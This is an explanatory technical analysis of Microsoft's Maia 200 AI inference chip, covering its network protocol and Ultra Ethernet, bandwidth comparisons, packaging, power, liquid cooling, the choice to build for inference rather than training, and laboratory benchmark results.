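ATL encrypts data on the sending chip, and only the receiving chip decrypts it. The encryption uses AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, a standard method that also lets the receiver detect any change to a packet. The switches can read the addresses but not the users' data.

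### The link to Ultra Ethernet

Ultra Ethernet is an open standard for AI and supercomputer networks, developed by a consortium that includes Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Cisco, Intel and Meta. It shares many features with ATL, including entropy values, spraying, selective retransmission and AES-GCM. Xu and colleagues write that ATL influenced the standard and that its messaging scheme inspired the AI Base profile, the simplest of the standard's three sets of features.

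The dates support the claim about messaging. Microsoft filed the patent *Message communication between integrated computing devices* (Goel, Heddes and colleagues, 2024) in March 2021, about a year before the companies behind Ultra Ethernet began talks. The patent describes a network controller that sends data once it has matched a send notification with a receive notification from the other chip. Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues cite the patent when explaining the receiver-initiated option in AI Base. Torsten Hoefler is an inventor on the patent and an author of both papers, but the Ultra Ethernet paper also has authors from Broadcom, AMD, Cisco and other companies.

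Ultra Ethernet's designers built it mainly for networks that drop packets when overloaded, while ATL runs on a network that uses PFC to avoid dropping them. They designed version 1.0 for links of 10 to 150 metres between servers and left the fast local links between accelerators to possible later versions, whereas Microsoft uses ATL for both.

### Ethernet and direct links against switched fabrics

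Guthrie says in the announcement that the network avoids "proprietary fabrics". Microsoft can buy switches and cables from several suppliers and use its existing Ethernet tools. But ATL is Microsoft's own protocol, so Maia 200 chips are no more interchangeable with other vendors' chips than Nvidia's are.

The main proprietary alternative is NVLink, Nvidia's network for connecting accelerators. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Multiplane Network Architecture at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that NVLink Fusion, the version for other companies' chips, connects 72 of them at 3.6 TB/s each. Nvidia usually counts both directions, so this is probably 1.8 TB/s each way. Nvidia argued in the same talk that AI data centres need five purpose-built networks because one general network cannot do all the jobs well. Microsoft uses a single network for all traffic between Maia chips, and ServeTheHome's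 report on the Maia talk says this simplifies operation.

Ethernet does not require direct links. AMD's Helios sends all traffic between its 72 GPUs through Ethernet switches at 1.8 TB/s each way, the same as the probable NVLink figure. The bandwidth gap between Maia and NVLink therefore comes mostly from how many links Microsoft gave the chip and where it connected them.

| | Maia 200 | AMD Helios | Nvidia NVLink |
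|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Ethernet with ATL | Ethernet with AMD's UALoE | NVLink |
| Chips in the fastest group | 4 | 72 | 72 |
| Bandwidth per chip in the group, each way | 1.0 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s (probable) |
| Bandwidth per chip to other groups, each way | 0.4 TB/s; 0.13 TB/s between busy racks | up to 0.3 TB/s | 0.2 TB/s (Rubin GPUs) |

Maia 200 is at the greatest disadvantage when a model needs more than four chips but no more than 72. Direct links are also less flexible. If one chip in a quad fails, a replacement on another tray must communicate over the slower switched links, whereas in a switched group any free chip could take over at full speed.

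Microsoft argues for the design mainly on cost. Xu and colleagues say the network accounts for less than 20% of the system's cost, which they attribute to the on-die controllers and the direct links, which reduce the need for switches and cables. They do not give the cost of a switched alternative or say whether the 20% includes the cost of the die area the controllers occupy.

Mixture-of-experts models are the hardest test of this choice. Suppose the 60-layer model sends each token to eight experts, using 1 byte per number on the way there and 2 bytes on the way back, and each chip handles 128 tokens at a time. Each chip then sends about 25 MB per layer. The times below assume that tokens use all experts equally.

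| Location of the experts | Limiting bandwidth | Transmission time per token |
|---|---|---|
| 4 chips on one Maia tray | 300 GB/s per neighbour | 1.3 ms |
| 48 chips in one Maia rack | 400 GB/s | 3.5 ms |
| 192 chips in four Maia racks | 133 GB/s | 8.5 ms |
| 48 chips in a switched group | 1,800 GB/s | 0.8 ms |

Operators have a reason to use more chips, because each chip then holds fewer experts and reads fewer weights. With a target of 20 to 30 ms per token, 3.5 ms of communication is acceptable, especially if the chips calculate during part of that time. At 8.5 ms, communication would take up 28% to 43% of the target.

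Dighe and Levin defend the leaner network by arguing that inference needs only "moderate synchronization", while training puts extreme all-to-all pressure on a network. Xu and colleagues, however, say that mixture-of-experts models often need all-to-all communication "at extremely high bandwidths". In Microsoft's own benchmarks, all-to-all peaks at 655 GB/s, about half the speed of all-reduce. The network looks adequate for models whose experts fit in one rack. An operator who spreads a model's experts over several racks would have to place those that often work together in the same rack, or accept slower answers.

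## Design documents: package, power and liquid cooling

At 750 W each, the 48 Maia 200 chips in a rack give off 36 kW of heat. Cloud computing and storage systems typically stay below 20 kW, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating industry-wide innovations in datacenter infrastructure and security*, and many of the company's buildings date from when air could cool everything in them.

### The package

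The processor die and its six HBM stacks sit side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin piece of silicon that contains only wiring. The interposer rests on a larger substrate, which connects the package to the circuit board. TSMC calls this method CoWoS-S (chip on wafer on substrate, with a silicon interposer). Xu and colleagues report a package size of 75 × 75 mm, so the die covers about 15% of the package's area.

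The memory needs the interposer because it has so many connections. Each HBM3e stack has 1,024 data wires, which makes 6,144 for the chip, and each wire has to carry about 9.1 gigabits per second to reach 7 TB/s. A circuit board can't fit that many wires into a few millimetres, but a silicon interposer can because its wires are much finer.

The package also has to deliver 750 W at a low voltage. Microsoft has not published the chip's voltages, but at 0.75 V, a plausible value for a 3 nm process, 750 W requires a current of 1,000 amperes. A resistance of only 0.05 milliohms in the supply path would then waste 50 W and lower the voltage by 0.05 V. Xu and colleagues report that 19 metal layers distribute the power.

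### Tray and rack

Each tray has four accelerators and a host processor. NAND Research identifies the host as a single Cobalt 200, Microsoft's Arm-based chip for general computing. The Cobalt 200 has 132 cores (Speirs, 2026, *Silicon to Systems*). The accelerators connect to the host through PCIe, the usual link between a processor and its add-on devices.

The 12 trays share the rack with the first-tier network switches. The 36 kW figure excludes these switches, the 12 host processors, ordinary memory and power conversion losses. Microsoft has not published the total power for a rack. The 880 W in the table that heise online reprinted may be closer to what each accelerator needs with its surrounding parts. In that case, 48 of them would give off 42 kW of heat.

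Maia 100 had a custom rack with extra room for power and network cables. For Maia 200, Microsoft used the same rack, power and mechanical standards as for the GPU systems it buys from other companies. Dighe and Levin write that this lets different accelerators share a data centre without specially preparing the site.

### Clock settings for prefill and decode

The power that transistors use for switching is roughly proportional to

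voltage² × frequency.

A lower clock frequency usually allows a lower voltage, so power falls faster than speed. Adjusting the two together is called dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS). Each of Maia 200's four clusters has its own frequency domain, so its clock can run at a different speed from the others. The global NoC and the HBM subsystem also have separate domains.

Suppose the clusters use 400 W (an invented figure) for switching at 2 GHz. If the operator lowers their clock by 20% and their voltage by 10%, switching power falls to 0.8 × 0.9² = 65% of what it was, or 259 W. That saves 141 W per chip and 6.8 kW per rack.

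Prefill would take up to 25% longer at the lower clock, but decode might not slow down. The FP8 peak falls from 4,719 to 3,775 teraflop/s, which lowers the ridge point from 674 to 539 operations per byte. A decode batch of 100 users with one-byte weights performs only 200 operations per byte of weights, so memory bandwidth is still the limit. The decode configuration that Xu and colleagues describe therefore lowers the compute clock and keeps the memory clocks high. The NoC needs its own clock because it carries data from the HBM and has to keep delivering 7 TB/s while the clusters slow down.

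The real saving could be smaller. The vector processors, which attention needs for softmax, probably slow down with the rest of their cluster. Xu and colleagues mention separate frequencies for the clusters but not separate voltages. If all four clusters share one supply, slowing one of them by 20% saves only 20% of its switching power, because the voltage has to stay high enough for the fastest cluster. Microsoft hasn't published speed or power measurements for the prefill or decode settings.

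### From the die to the coolant

If nearly all of the 750 W comes from the die, each square centimetre of it gives off about 87 W, more than ten times as much as a 2 kW hotplate 18 cm across. The heat first crosses the packaging layers on top of the die, which protect it and spread heat away from hot spots. Bolgar, in *AI chips are getting hotter*, compares these layers to blankets because they also hold heat in. Above them is the cold plate. Cool liquid flows through channels inside the plate, absorbs heat and leaves through a hose, without touching the chip.

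To a first approximation,

die temperature = temperature of the incoming coolant + power × thermal resistance.

Thermal resistance is how many degrees the die warms above the coolant temperature for each watt. With a hypothetical resistance of 0.04 °C per watt and coolant at 35 °C, a die would reach 35 + 30 = 65 °C at 750 W and 55 °C at 500 W. Microsoft has not disclosed Maia 200's coolant temperatures, coolant composition or maximum allowed die temperature, so outsiders can't tell how much margin the cooling has.

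The flow the rack needs is easier to estimate. One kilogram of water takes up 4.18 kilojoules for each degree it warms. If the water warms by 10 °C as it passes through the cold plates, carrying away 36 kW requires

36 ÷ (4.18 × 10) = 0.86 kg per second,

or about 52 litres a minute. Each chip gets a little over one litre. At 42 kW the flow would be 61 litres a minute, if the cold plates took up all of that heat. The table compares water with air for the 36 kW.

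| Temperature rise | Water per minute | Air per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 103 litres | 358 m³ |
| 10 °C | 52 litres | 179 m³ |
| 20 °C | 26 litres | 90 m³ |

To remove the same amount of heat with the same temperature rise, air needs roughly 3,500 times the volume of liquid. Moving that much air through 12 densely packed trays would take large heat sinks and powerful fans. DatacenterDynamics' *Air-assisted direct liquid cooling* explains, in a discussion of Maia 100, that liquid cooling allows smaller trays whose fans use less energy. Some air must still flow through the rack to cool parts without a cold plate. Microsoft has not listed which parts of a Maia 200 tray have cold plates.

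### Liquid-cooled chips in air-cooled buildings

Dighe and Levin write that Maia 200 can go into both air-cooled and liquid-cooled data centres. Xu and colleagues state that the package is liquid cooled, so the chips use liquid cooling in both kinds of data centre. The two differ in what cools the liquid.

In a liquid-cooled building, a coolant distribution unit usually passes heat from the racks' liquid to the building's own water circuit through a heat exchanger. The two liquids stay separate, as the *Liquid Cooling Logistics and Integration White Paper* describes. It comes from the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group whose members share hardware designs. Microsoft also plans for buildings that contain both air-cooled and liquid-cooled equipment. *Flexible Cooling for AI Growth* (Bianchini, Solomon and colleagues, 2026) describes a zonal design that matches the cooling to the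 hardware.

An air-cooled building has no water circuit for the racks, so Microsoft places a heat exchanger unit (HXU) beside them. In the design illustrated in Microsoft's *Liquid cooling heat exchanger units* (2025), pumps send the warm coolant from the cold plates through a heat exchanger core. Fans draw chilled air from the cold aisle in front of the racks through the core and blow it out hot at the back. The cooled liquid then returns to the chips.

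The HXU moves all 36 kW of heat from the trays into the room's air, along with the heat from its own pumps and fans, and the air conditioning has to remove it. The coolant can't get colder than the air that cools it. If the cold aisle warms by 5 °C, the coolant and the chips warm by about as much, unless the fans or pumps speed up.

An old data hall can probably support this equipment because it takes up more floor. Microsoft's HXUs are two floor tiles wide, so a single-width rack with its own HXU occupies three tile widths. The accelerators' 36 kW then averages 12 kW per tile width, which is within the range of ordinary cloud racks, but two-thirds of the width holds no computers.

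Microsoft has not disclosed how much electricity the HXU uses with Maia 200. Fan power is airflow times pressure, divided by efficiency. Assuming illustrative values of 200 pascals for pressure and 50% for efficiency, moving 179 m³ of air a minute would need 1.2 kW, or 3% of the accelerators' power. The pumps would add to this. Xu and colleagues put Maia 200's energy saving over Microsoft's other accelerators at 15%, so it would be useful to know whether they counted the energy used for cooling.

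A "closed loop" recirculates the same coolant. Speirs writes that Maia's cooling therefore needs no additional water under the conditions Microsoft designed it for. This applies to the loop at the rack; a building that evaporates water to get rid of its heat would still consume some.

### From the sidekick to the second-generation HXU

The first unit of this kind was Maia 100's "sidekick". Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft Unveils Custom-Designed Data Center AI Chips, Racks and Liquid Cooling* likens it to a car's radiator. Microsoft explained in a later post that the sidekick cooled the accelerators and their host processors. It had no plumbing outside the rack. Neither description gives its capacity.

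In October 2024, Microsoft announced it was contributing the design of a more advanced HXU to the OCP so that other companies could use it. *Liquid Cooling in Air Cooled Data Centers on Microsoft Azure*, by Microsoft (2024), credits the manufacturers Delta and Ingrasys as partners and describes a double-wide cabinet that can give off more heat. Technicians can replace its pumps, fans, filters and sensors on site. The fans are at the rear, so their heat does not warm the air before it reaches the core. Leak-detection ropes and drip pans limit the damage if a connection fails. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the unit could cool Nvidia's accelerators as well as Maia.

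Microsoft presented another version a year later in *Next Generation HXU* (andy_reg, 2025), a post on its infrastructure blog.

| | Sidekick for Maia 100 (2023) | HXU shared through the OCP (2024) | Next-generation HXU (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | not given | not given | over 240 kW per rack, twice the "first-generation HXU" |
| Width | not given | double-wide | two tiles, the same as the previous HXU |
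| Pumps and fans | not given | replaceable on site | modular, with spares built in |
| Power supply | not given | not given | redundant feeds |

The built-in spares matter because a liquid loop heats up quickly. If the loop contains 50 litres of water and the fans stop while the pumps keep running, 36 kW warms the water by 10 °C in about a minute. If the pumps stop, the chips overheat even sooner. Microsoft designed the new unit for more than 99.9% uptime, which allows up to 8.8 hours of downtime a year.

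In announcing Maia 200, Guthrie mentions a "second-generation, closed loop, liquid cooling Heat Exchanger Unit" but gives no capacity or model. The 2025 unit is the likelier match, since Microsoft had compared it with a "first-generation HXU" three months earlier. However, the post with that comparison does not mention Maia 200, and the 2024 design could be the second generation if the sidekick counts as the first.

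Capacity doesn't settle the question, because the 2025 unit can remove more than six times the heat of a rack's accelerators, and a unit with half its capacity would still have plenty to spare. Microsoft built the newer HXU for accelerator racks that can exceed 200 kW, far more than a Maia 200 rack is likely to need. One HXU might therefore serve several Maia racks, and the 2024 design already allowed different combinations of units and racks. This would take up less floor space but release more heat into the room at one spot.

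### Microfluidics

Microsoft has also tested microfluidic cooling, in which liquid flows through tiny channels, about as wide as a human hair, etched into the back of a chip. Bolgar reports that in laboratory tests announced in September 2025, this removed heat up to three times as well as cold plates did and reduced the maximum temperature rise inside a GPU by 65%.

The two results are consistent, since a third of the thermal resistance gives a third of the temperature rise. In the earlier example, the die would be 10 °C warmer than the coolant instead of 30 °C. Coolant at 55 °C would keep it at the same 65 °C, and the building would use less energy for chilling. The chip is difficult to make because channels that are too shallow can clog, the silicon may break if they are too deep, and the package has to be leak-proof.

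Maia 200 almost certainly uses cold plates. The day after its launch, Speirs wrote of the Maia platform that "coolant flows directly across the surface of the chip", which would literally mean there is no cold plate, but the wording is probably loose. Guthrie, Dighe and Levin, and Xu and colleagues do not mention microfluidics in their accounts of the chip, and Microsoft's resource page for Maia 200 only links to Bolgar's article. Bolgar wrote that Microsoft was still investigating how to build microfluidic channels into future generations of its own chips, and Maia 200 was in a data centre four months later.

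## The case for building for inference and not training

Microsoft argues that a chip designed only to run models can produce tokens more cheaply than one that also has to train them. Part of the argument rests on the number of tokens AI systems generate, which Xu and colleagues estimate to be at least 1.2 trillion a day worldwide. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token and inference takes two, so a model trained on 10 trillion tokens has to process 30 trillion during inference to use as much arithmetic as its training did. At the estimated rate, the world's AI systems generate that many tokens in 25 days.

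The paper converts its estimate into a sustained 6.85 exaflop/s (6,850 petaflop/s) for a model with 8 billion weights. At two operations per weight, the result should be 0.22 exaflop/s. The paper may also have counted prompts, but they would have to be about 30 times as long as the answers to explain the difference.

### Service targets

The hardware part of the argument starts from the service targets of 300 to 4,000 milliseconds for the first token and 20 to 30 milliseconds for each later one. After the first token, a user therefore receives 33 to 50 tokens per second.

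The first target depends mostly on how fast the chip does arithmetic. If the trillion-weight model from the earlier examples uses all its weights for every token, a 30,000-token prompt takes 60 quadrillion operations. At peak FP8 speed, a tray of four Maia 200 chips would finish in 3 seconds, within the 4,000 milliseconds. Meeting the 300-millisecond target would take 40 chips running at peak speed.

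The second target mostly tests memory bandwidth. In 20 milliseconds, a tray can read 560 GB. The weights take up 531 GB in MXFP4, which leaves 29 GB for KV caches, enough for two conversations of 100,000 tokens. In 30 milliseconds, the tray can read 840 GB and serve 25 such conversations. The extra 10 milliseconds per token allow twelve times as many conversations, but even then the weight multiplications occupy the tensor units only 4% of the time.

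### How many users must share a weight

An FP4 weight with its share of the scale takes up 0.53 bytes. Each sequence (one user's conversation in the batch) needs two operations per weight. At its published FP4 peak, Maia 200 can perform about 1,450 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from HBM. Leaving the KV cache aside, arithmetic becomes the limit at

1,449 × 0.531 ÷ 2 = 385 sequences.

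| Weights | Arithmetic | Bytes per weight | Operations per byte at the ridge | Sequences needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 | FP4 | 0.53 | 1,449 | 385 |
| MXFP4 | FP8 | 0.53 | 725 | 192 |
| MXFP8 | FP8 | 1.03 | 725 | 374 |
| BF16 | BF16 | 2 | 181 | 181 |

Going from FP8 to FP4 hardly changes the number of sequences that must be batched together to use the chip's full compute, because the chip both reads and multiplies about twice as many weights per second. With small batches, nearly all the benefit of FP4 comes from reading fewer bytes.

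### Long contexts and mixtures of experts

Once the KV cache is included, even 385 sequences may not be enough. Each added sequence brings more arithmetic but also another cache to read. If *W* is the size of the weights in bytes, *N* the number of weights each token uses, *r* the ridge point and *c* the size of one cache, the threshold is

sequences = *W* ÷ (2*N* ÷ *r* − *c*).

For the trillion-weight model, 2*N* ÷ *r* is 1.38 GB, the amount of data the chips can read in the time they take to calculate one token. If each user's cache is larger than this, adding a user adds more reading time than calculation time, so arithmetic can't become the limit at any batch size. At 122,880 bytes per token, the cache reaches this size after about 11,200 tokens.

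A mixture-of-experts model reaches that point much sooner. Suppose it also has a trillion weights, all in experts, and sends each token to two of 64 experts per layer. Each token then uses only one thirty-second of the weights, but the chips still have to read all of them for a large batch.

| Tokens in each conversation | Sequences needed, all weights used | Sequences needed, 2 of 64 experts used |
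|---|---|---|
| 0 | 385 | 12,300 |
| 200 | 392 | 28,600 |
| 5,000 | 694 | no batch is large enough |
| 10,000 | 3,500 | no batch is large enough |
| 20,000 | no batch is large enough | no batch is large enough |

For mixture-of-experts models, the cutoff is about 350 tokens, less than a page of text. Some models have more compact caches, which raise the cutoff in proportion. Speculative decoding also raises it. A small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, so each byte read is used in more operations. But Xu and colleagues expect contexts of hundreds of thousands to millions of tokens, and neither method raises the cutoff close to that.

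These figures support building a chip around memory and data movement, but they don't show why a chip for decode needs 10 petaflop/s. The best justification for that much arithmetic is prefill.

### What training needs in addition

Training starts with a forward pass, in which the model processes text much as it does in prefill. The software then compares the predictions with the real text and works backwards through the layers to compute a gradient for each weight, which shows how to change the weight to reduce the error. This backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. It also needs the activations from the forward pass, so the chips must store them or compute them again. In inference, a chip can discard most activations as soon as the next layer has used them.

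An optimiser then updates the weights. The widely used Adam optimiser keeps running averages of each gradient and of its square. The table shows a common training setup.

| Stored for each weight | Inference in MXFP4 | Training in BF16 with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Weight used in multiplications | 0.53 bytes | 2 bytes |
| Gradient | – | 2 bytes |
| More precise FP32 copy of the weight | – | 4 bytes |
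| Adam's two averages | – | 8 bytes |
| Total for a trillion weights | 531 GB | 16 TB |

Without activations, 16 TB already fills the HBM of 75 Maia 200 chips. The same model needs three chips for inference.

Training also uses wider number formats for at least part of the work, because gradients vary greatly in size and many updates are tiny compared with the weights they change. Maia 200 is an eighth as fast in BF16 as in FP4. Training the trillion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations if every token uses all the weights. A full network of 6,144 chips would need at least 89 days in BF16, or 22 days in FP8.

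A low BF16 rate doesn't prove that a chip is only for inference. Amazon offers Trainium3 for training as well, though its BF16 rate is 671 teraflop/s according to Shrout, about half of Maia 200's. Both chips run BF16 at roughly a quarter of their FP8 speed, while Google's TPU v7 runs it at half. Maia 200 also has some features that are more useful in training, including the E5M2 version of FP8, which engineers often choose for gradients because of its wide range, and stochastic rounding, which keeps small updates from always being rounded away.

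Maia 200 chips could train a large model. Techzine estimates that around 5,000 of them could have trained GPT-4 as fast as the roughly 25,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs that OpenAI used. Each A100 peaks at 312 teraflop/s in BF16, so matching the A100s' combined peak in that format would take about 6,150 Maia 200s, almost exactly the maximum number that the two-tier network can connect.

The third need is synchronisation. Large training runs usually keep many copies of the model, each processing different text, and average their gradients before every update. With 64 copies, each spread over 96 chips, every chip holds 20.8 GB of gradients and sends about 41 GB per update in a standard ring exchange. This takes 0.31 seconds at the 133 GB/s available to each chip between racks when the racks are busy.

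How much time the exchange adds depends on the model. If each update covers 16 million tokens and every token uses all the weights, the arithmetic takes at least 12.3 seconds in BF16, so the exchange adds no more than 2.5%. In the model with 64 experts, the arithmetic takes 0.39 seconds but the gradients are just as large, so the exchange could add 80% unless the chips keep calculating during it. Mixtures of experts also exchange activations in the forward and backward passes. Dighe and Levin's argument that training needs a more expensive network is therefore much stronger for these models.

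Training also makes all the chips wait for one another, and a single failure can stop the whole run. In inference, a failure usually interrupts only the users whose model runs on the affected group of chips. Xu and colleagues note that large training systems have hundreds of thousands of accelerators, a number that Maia 200's network could reach only with more tiers of switches.

### The decision in 2022 and 2023

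Saurabh Dighe, a Microsoft vice president and co-author of the architecture post, explained the decision on the semiconductor podcast Semi Doped in January 2026. The hosts' summary of the episode, *An Interview with Microsoft's Saurabh Dighe About Maia 200*, calls Maia 100 a "pre-GPT accelerator" and Maia 200 a chip for the large multimodal models that came afterwards. Microsoft bet on inference in 2022 and 2023, before there were reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering.

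According to the summary, Microsoft aimed for the best price-performance for inference and decided early against pursuing the highest peak performance or covering both training and inference. Dighe said either alternative would have made Maia very different, with a higher TDP and other trade-offs.

A chip for both training and inference would probably have had faster BF16 arithmetic. To run BF16 at half its FP8 rate, as the TPU v7 does, Maia 200 would need to do twice as many BF16 multiplications per cycle in each tile. BF16 multipliers are large and the die is already close to the reticle limit, so Microsoft would have had to give up some tiles, SRAM or network controllers to make room for more.

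The dates in Dighe's account are plausible. Techzine puts the time from initial design to rollout at 18 to 36 months, and 36 months before the launch was January 2023. But Dighe gave this account after the launch, and Microsoft has not published the designs it rejected or their estimated costs, so outsiders can't tell how much of the claimed 30% gain in performance per dollar comes from leaving out training and how much comes from a newer manufacturing process or from not paying another chip company's profit margin.

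### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Microsoft also plans to use Maia 200 in model development. According to Guthrie's announcement, the company's Superintelligence team will use it for synthetic data generation and reinforcement learning, both of which involve a great deal of inference.

One model makes synthetic data by writing text or problems, and often another checks and filters them. The results are used to train a later model. The chips that generate the data don't need to compute gradients.

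Reinforcement learning is more closely tied to training. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program or a second model scores them. Training chips then adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and send the new weights back to the inference chips for the next round.

Decoding an answer takes two operations per weight for each token, while training on it takes about six. But decoding uses the hardware much less efficiently. If decoding reaches 4% of peak arithmetic throughput, as in the tray with 25 users, and training reaches an assumed 40% on chips with the same peak, decoding takes 77% of the total chip time. A cheaper inference chip could then save more than a cheaper training chip.

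In *Microsoft's Maia 200 Signals the XPU Shift Toward Reinforcement Learning*, Burke (2026) argues that these workloads suit the chip because they need bandwidth, quick responses and a very large number of repetitions. Burke acknowledges that narrow formats may limit the chip's use in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The analysis appeared the day after the launch and includes no measurements. Burke's firm, Futurum, discloses that it works or has worked with many technology companies, including those in the article.

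Number formats can cause trouble in reinforcement learning too. If Maia 200 generates answers in FP4 while other chips train the model in BF16, the answers come from a different model than the one being trained on them. The difference may not be small, given how much accuracy Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost in plain MXFP4. Burke expects that careful calibration will preserve accuracy. FP8 would be safer, but the chip would have to read almost twice as many bytes of weights, and decode could still be limited by bandwidth.

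The new weights also have to reach the inference chips after each update. Copying 531 GB over a hypothetical 400 Gb/s connection takes about 11 seconds. This delay is acceptable if each round lasts several minutes, but not if the weights change every few seconds.

There is little public evidence so far of how Microsoft uses the chip for reinforcement learning. Peddie reported in October that Maia 200 supports MAI, Microsoft's in-house model team, but did not mention that use.

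### If workloads change

Xu and colleagues describe Maia 200 as designed for "a very defined workload" but "not overspecialized". Andrew Wall, who runs the Maia programme, similarly told Techzine that the chip sits between a GPU and more specialised processors such as those from Cerebras and Groq. He expects it to be useful for four or five years, which would keep it in service until 2030 or 2031, seven to nine years after Microsoft chose inference.

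The claim that Maia 200 is flexible is convincing when it comes to changes in a model's mathematics. Programmers can write new operations for the vector processors, and the tensor units support convolutions and several number formats. Maia 200 could also suit a move toward diffusion models, which refine a whole output over many passes and so need a lot of arithmetic. Microsoft can also adjust the clocks for prefill or decode.

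Workloads that need more memory would be harder to accommodate, because software cannot add HBM or bandwidth to a finished chip. At a million tokens, one conversation in the trillion-weight example has a cache of 123 GB, and a tray has room for only two such caches beside the weights. Agents add to the demand for memory because they call a model many times and often carry a growing history from one call to the next.

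Microsoft can limit the risk by moving unsuitable work to the GPUs in its fleet. Dighe and Levin describe Maia 200 as part of a mixed fleet in which operators can schedule models on different hardware with the same tools. This protects customers better than it protects Microsoft's investment, because a chip with too little suitable work still costs Microsoft money.

Maia 300's design suggests that Microsoft still favours building for inference but wants more memory bandwidth relative to compute. Deutscher reports that the chip is again optimised for inference. Its memory bandwidth is 18 TB/s, about 2.5 times Maia 200's, but Peddie puts the increase in compute at no more than 36%. If that applies to FP4, the ridge point falls from about 1,450 operations per byte to 770 or less, and the batch needed to reach it falls from 385 sequences to about 204. Maia 300 also drops the fully connected quad.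 Direct links now join only pairs of accelerators, and switches connect all 96 in a rack, which should help with models whose experts don't fit on four chips.

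## Microsoft's laboratory measurements

In Microsoft's laboratory tests, Maia 200 came within 1% of its peak arithmetic rate on large matrix multiplications, but it used only about half of its memory bandwidth when that bandwidth was the limit.

### Matrix multiplication

Xu and colleagues timed 6,143 matrix multiplications of different sizes, all relevant to inference. The chip ran at 2 GHz with nine tiles per cluster. For each multiplication, it read both input matrices from HBM and wrote the result back. It repeated each multiplication for more than 1 millisecond, because a single small one is too short to time accurately. The inputs were BF16 or FP8, and the outputs were BF16 in both cases.

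| | BF16 inputs | FP8 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate at 2 GHz | 1,180 teraflop/s | 4,719 teraflop/s |
| Ridge point | 169 operations per byte | 674 operations per byte |
| Range of the tests | 85 to 5,000 operations per byte | 95 to 4,600 operations per byte |
| Best result, arithmetic-limited | 99.69% of peak | 96% of peak |
| Best result, memory-limited | 51.4% of bandwidth (3.6 TB/s) | 56% of bandwidth (3.9 TB/s) |

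The percentages are the best of thousands of results. Xu and colleagues plot the others but give no average. They also write that repeated measurements varied very little, though they don't say how much, and attribute this consistency to the lack of caches.

At 99.69% of peak, the tensor units lose about 3 microseconds in every millisecond, so the DMA engines must have had the next blocks ready almost every time. The FP8 result is slightly uncertain because the paper appears to misprint the peak as 4,785 teraflop/s. If the engineers divided by that number, the chip reached 97% of its real peak. Either way, its best FP8 rate is about 90% of the published 5,072 teraflop/s, a figure that requires a faster clock.

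According to the paper, BF16 multiplications exceed 90% of peak if they take more than 58 "Tflop", or 58 trillion operations. The largest multiplication in a layer of Qwen 2.5 7B would fall far short of that, taking only 2.2 trillion operations even for a 16,384-token prompt. The unit should probably be billions, since multiplying two 3,072 × 3,072 matrices takes 57.98 billion operations. In that case, the same Qwen multiplication passes the threshold with a prompt of about 430 tokens, roughly a page of text.

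### Half the memory bandwidth

The bandwidth results matter more for decode. At full bandwidth, a tray of four chips needs 19 milliseconds to read the trillion-weight model from the earlier examples. At 51.4% of that bandwidth it needs 37 milliseconds, and at 56% it needs 34. Both times exceed the target of 20 to 30 milliseconds per token, even before the chips read any user's cache.

Xu and colleagues attribute the low percentages to the small size of the matrices, since larger ones "quickly become compute bound". The chip exceeded 50% of peak bandwidth only when the inputs and output together took up more than 113.5 MiB, or 119 MB. Moving that much data takes 17 microseconds at 7 TB/s and 17 microseconds more at half that speed. Part of the extra time is probably spent starting the first transfers and finishing the last ones, which matters less in a longer operation.

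This explanation is plausible for the tests, but large matrices do not become compute-bound in decode with few users. When Qwen generates text for one user, even its largest matrix, at 1.09 GB, needs only about one operation per byte. The tests start at 85 operations per byte, which a 3,584 × 3,584 weight matrix in BF16 reaches only when the chip processes about 90 tokens at once. The tests therefore leave out long reads with little arithmetic, where Maia 200 might come much closer to 7 TB/s.

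A complete model could also hide some of the delay. The order of the weights is known in advance, so the DMA engines can start loading the next matrix before the current multiplication ends. Measuring how well this works requires running a complete model.

ServeTheHome wrote that Maia gets very close to its theoretical maximum in the matrix results shown at Hot Chips. Based on the percentages in the paper, this is true only of the compute-bound multiplications.

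### Attention

One Hot Chips slide listed an effective peak of 1.65 petaflop/s for attention. ServeTheHome's report does not give the number format or text length. At least part of the work must have used a format narrower than BF16, because the chip's published BF16 peak is 1.27 petaflop/s. If all of it ran in FP8 at 2 GHz, the result is 35% of the FP8 peak at that clock speed.

The vector processors may be limiting the tensor units' speed. For a model with 128 numbers per attention head, the tensor units perform 256 operations to compute each score and another 256 to apply it to the stored values. At 512 operations per score, 1.65 petaflop/s is equivalent to 3.2 trillion scores per second. The 36 vector processors have 256 lanes each, so at 2 GHz they have fewer than six lane-cycles per score to subtract the largest score, compute an exponential and add the result to a running total.

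Mixed formats could also explain the figure. If the chip computes the scores in FP8 and applies them in BF16, the combined peak is 1.89 petaflop/s, and 1.65 petaflop/s would be 87% of that peak.

The slide almost certainly describes prefill. In decode, Qwen's attention performs 7 operations per byte, so even at full memory bandwidth it can't exceed 49 teraflop/s.

The measured rates give a rough estimate of how long prefill takes. For a 16,384-token prompt, Qwen's attention takes 54 trillion operations, or 33 milliseconds at the rate on the slide. Multiplying by the weights takes another 214 trillion operations, or 47 milliseconds at the best FP8 rate. The total is 80 milliseconds, well within the strictest target of 300 milliseconds for the first token. Attention accounts for 20% of the operations but 41% of the time. Real prefill would take longer, because the estimate uses the best rates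 and leaves out normalisation and other steps. Xu and colleagues do not report a measured time to the first token.

### Exchanging data between eight chips

Xu and colleagues tested the network by running an operation called allgather on eight chips in two trays. Each chip starts with one piece of the data and ends with all eight. Operators need allgather when they divide weights or activations among chips.

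The engineers compared the results with a lower limit on the time:

shortest time = the larger of (4 microseconds) and (data received ÷ 1.4 TB/s).

Four microseconds is their estimate of the longest delay for a small message that passes through the switches. With eight chips, this delay is the limit until each chip contributes about 0.8 MB. Maia 200 reached 78% of the latency bound, which corresponds to about 5.1 microseconds, and 94% of the bandwidth bound, or 1.32 TB/s. (The paper prints the bandwidth as 1.4 TiB/s, but 94% of that would be more than the links can carry.)

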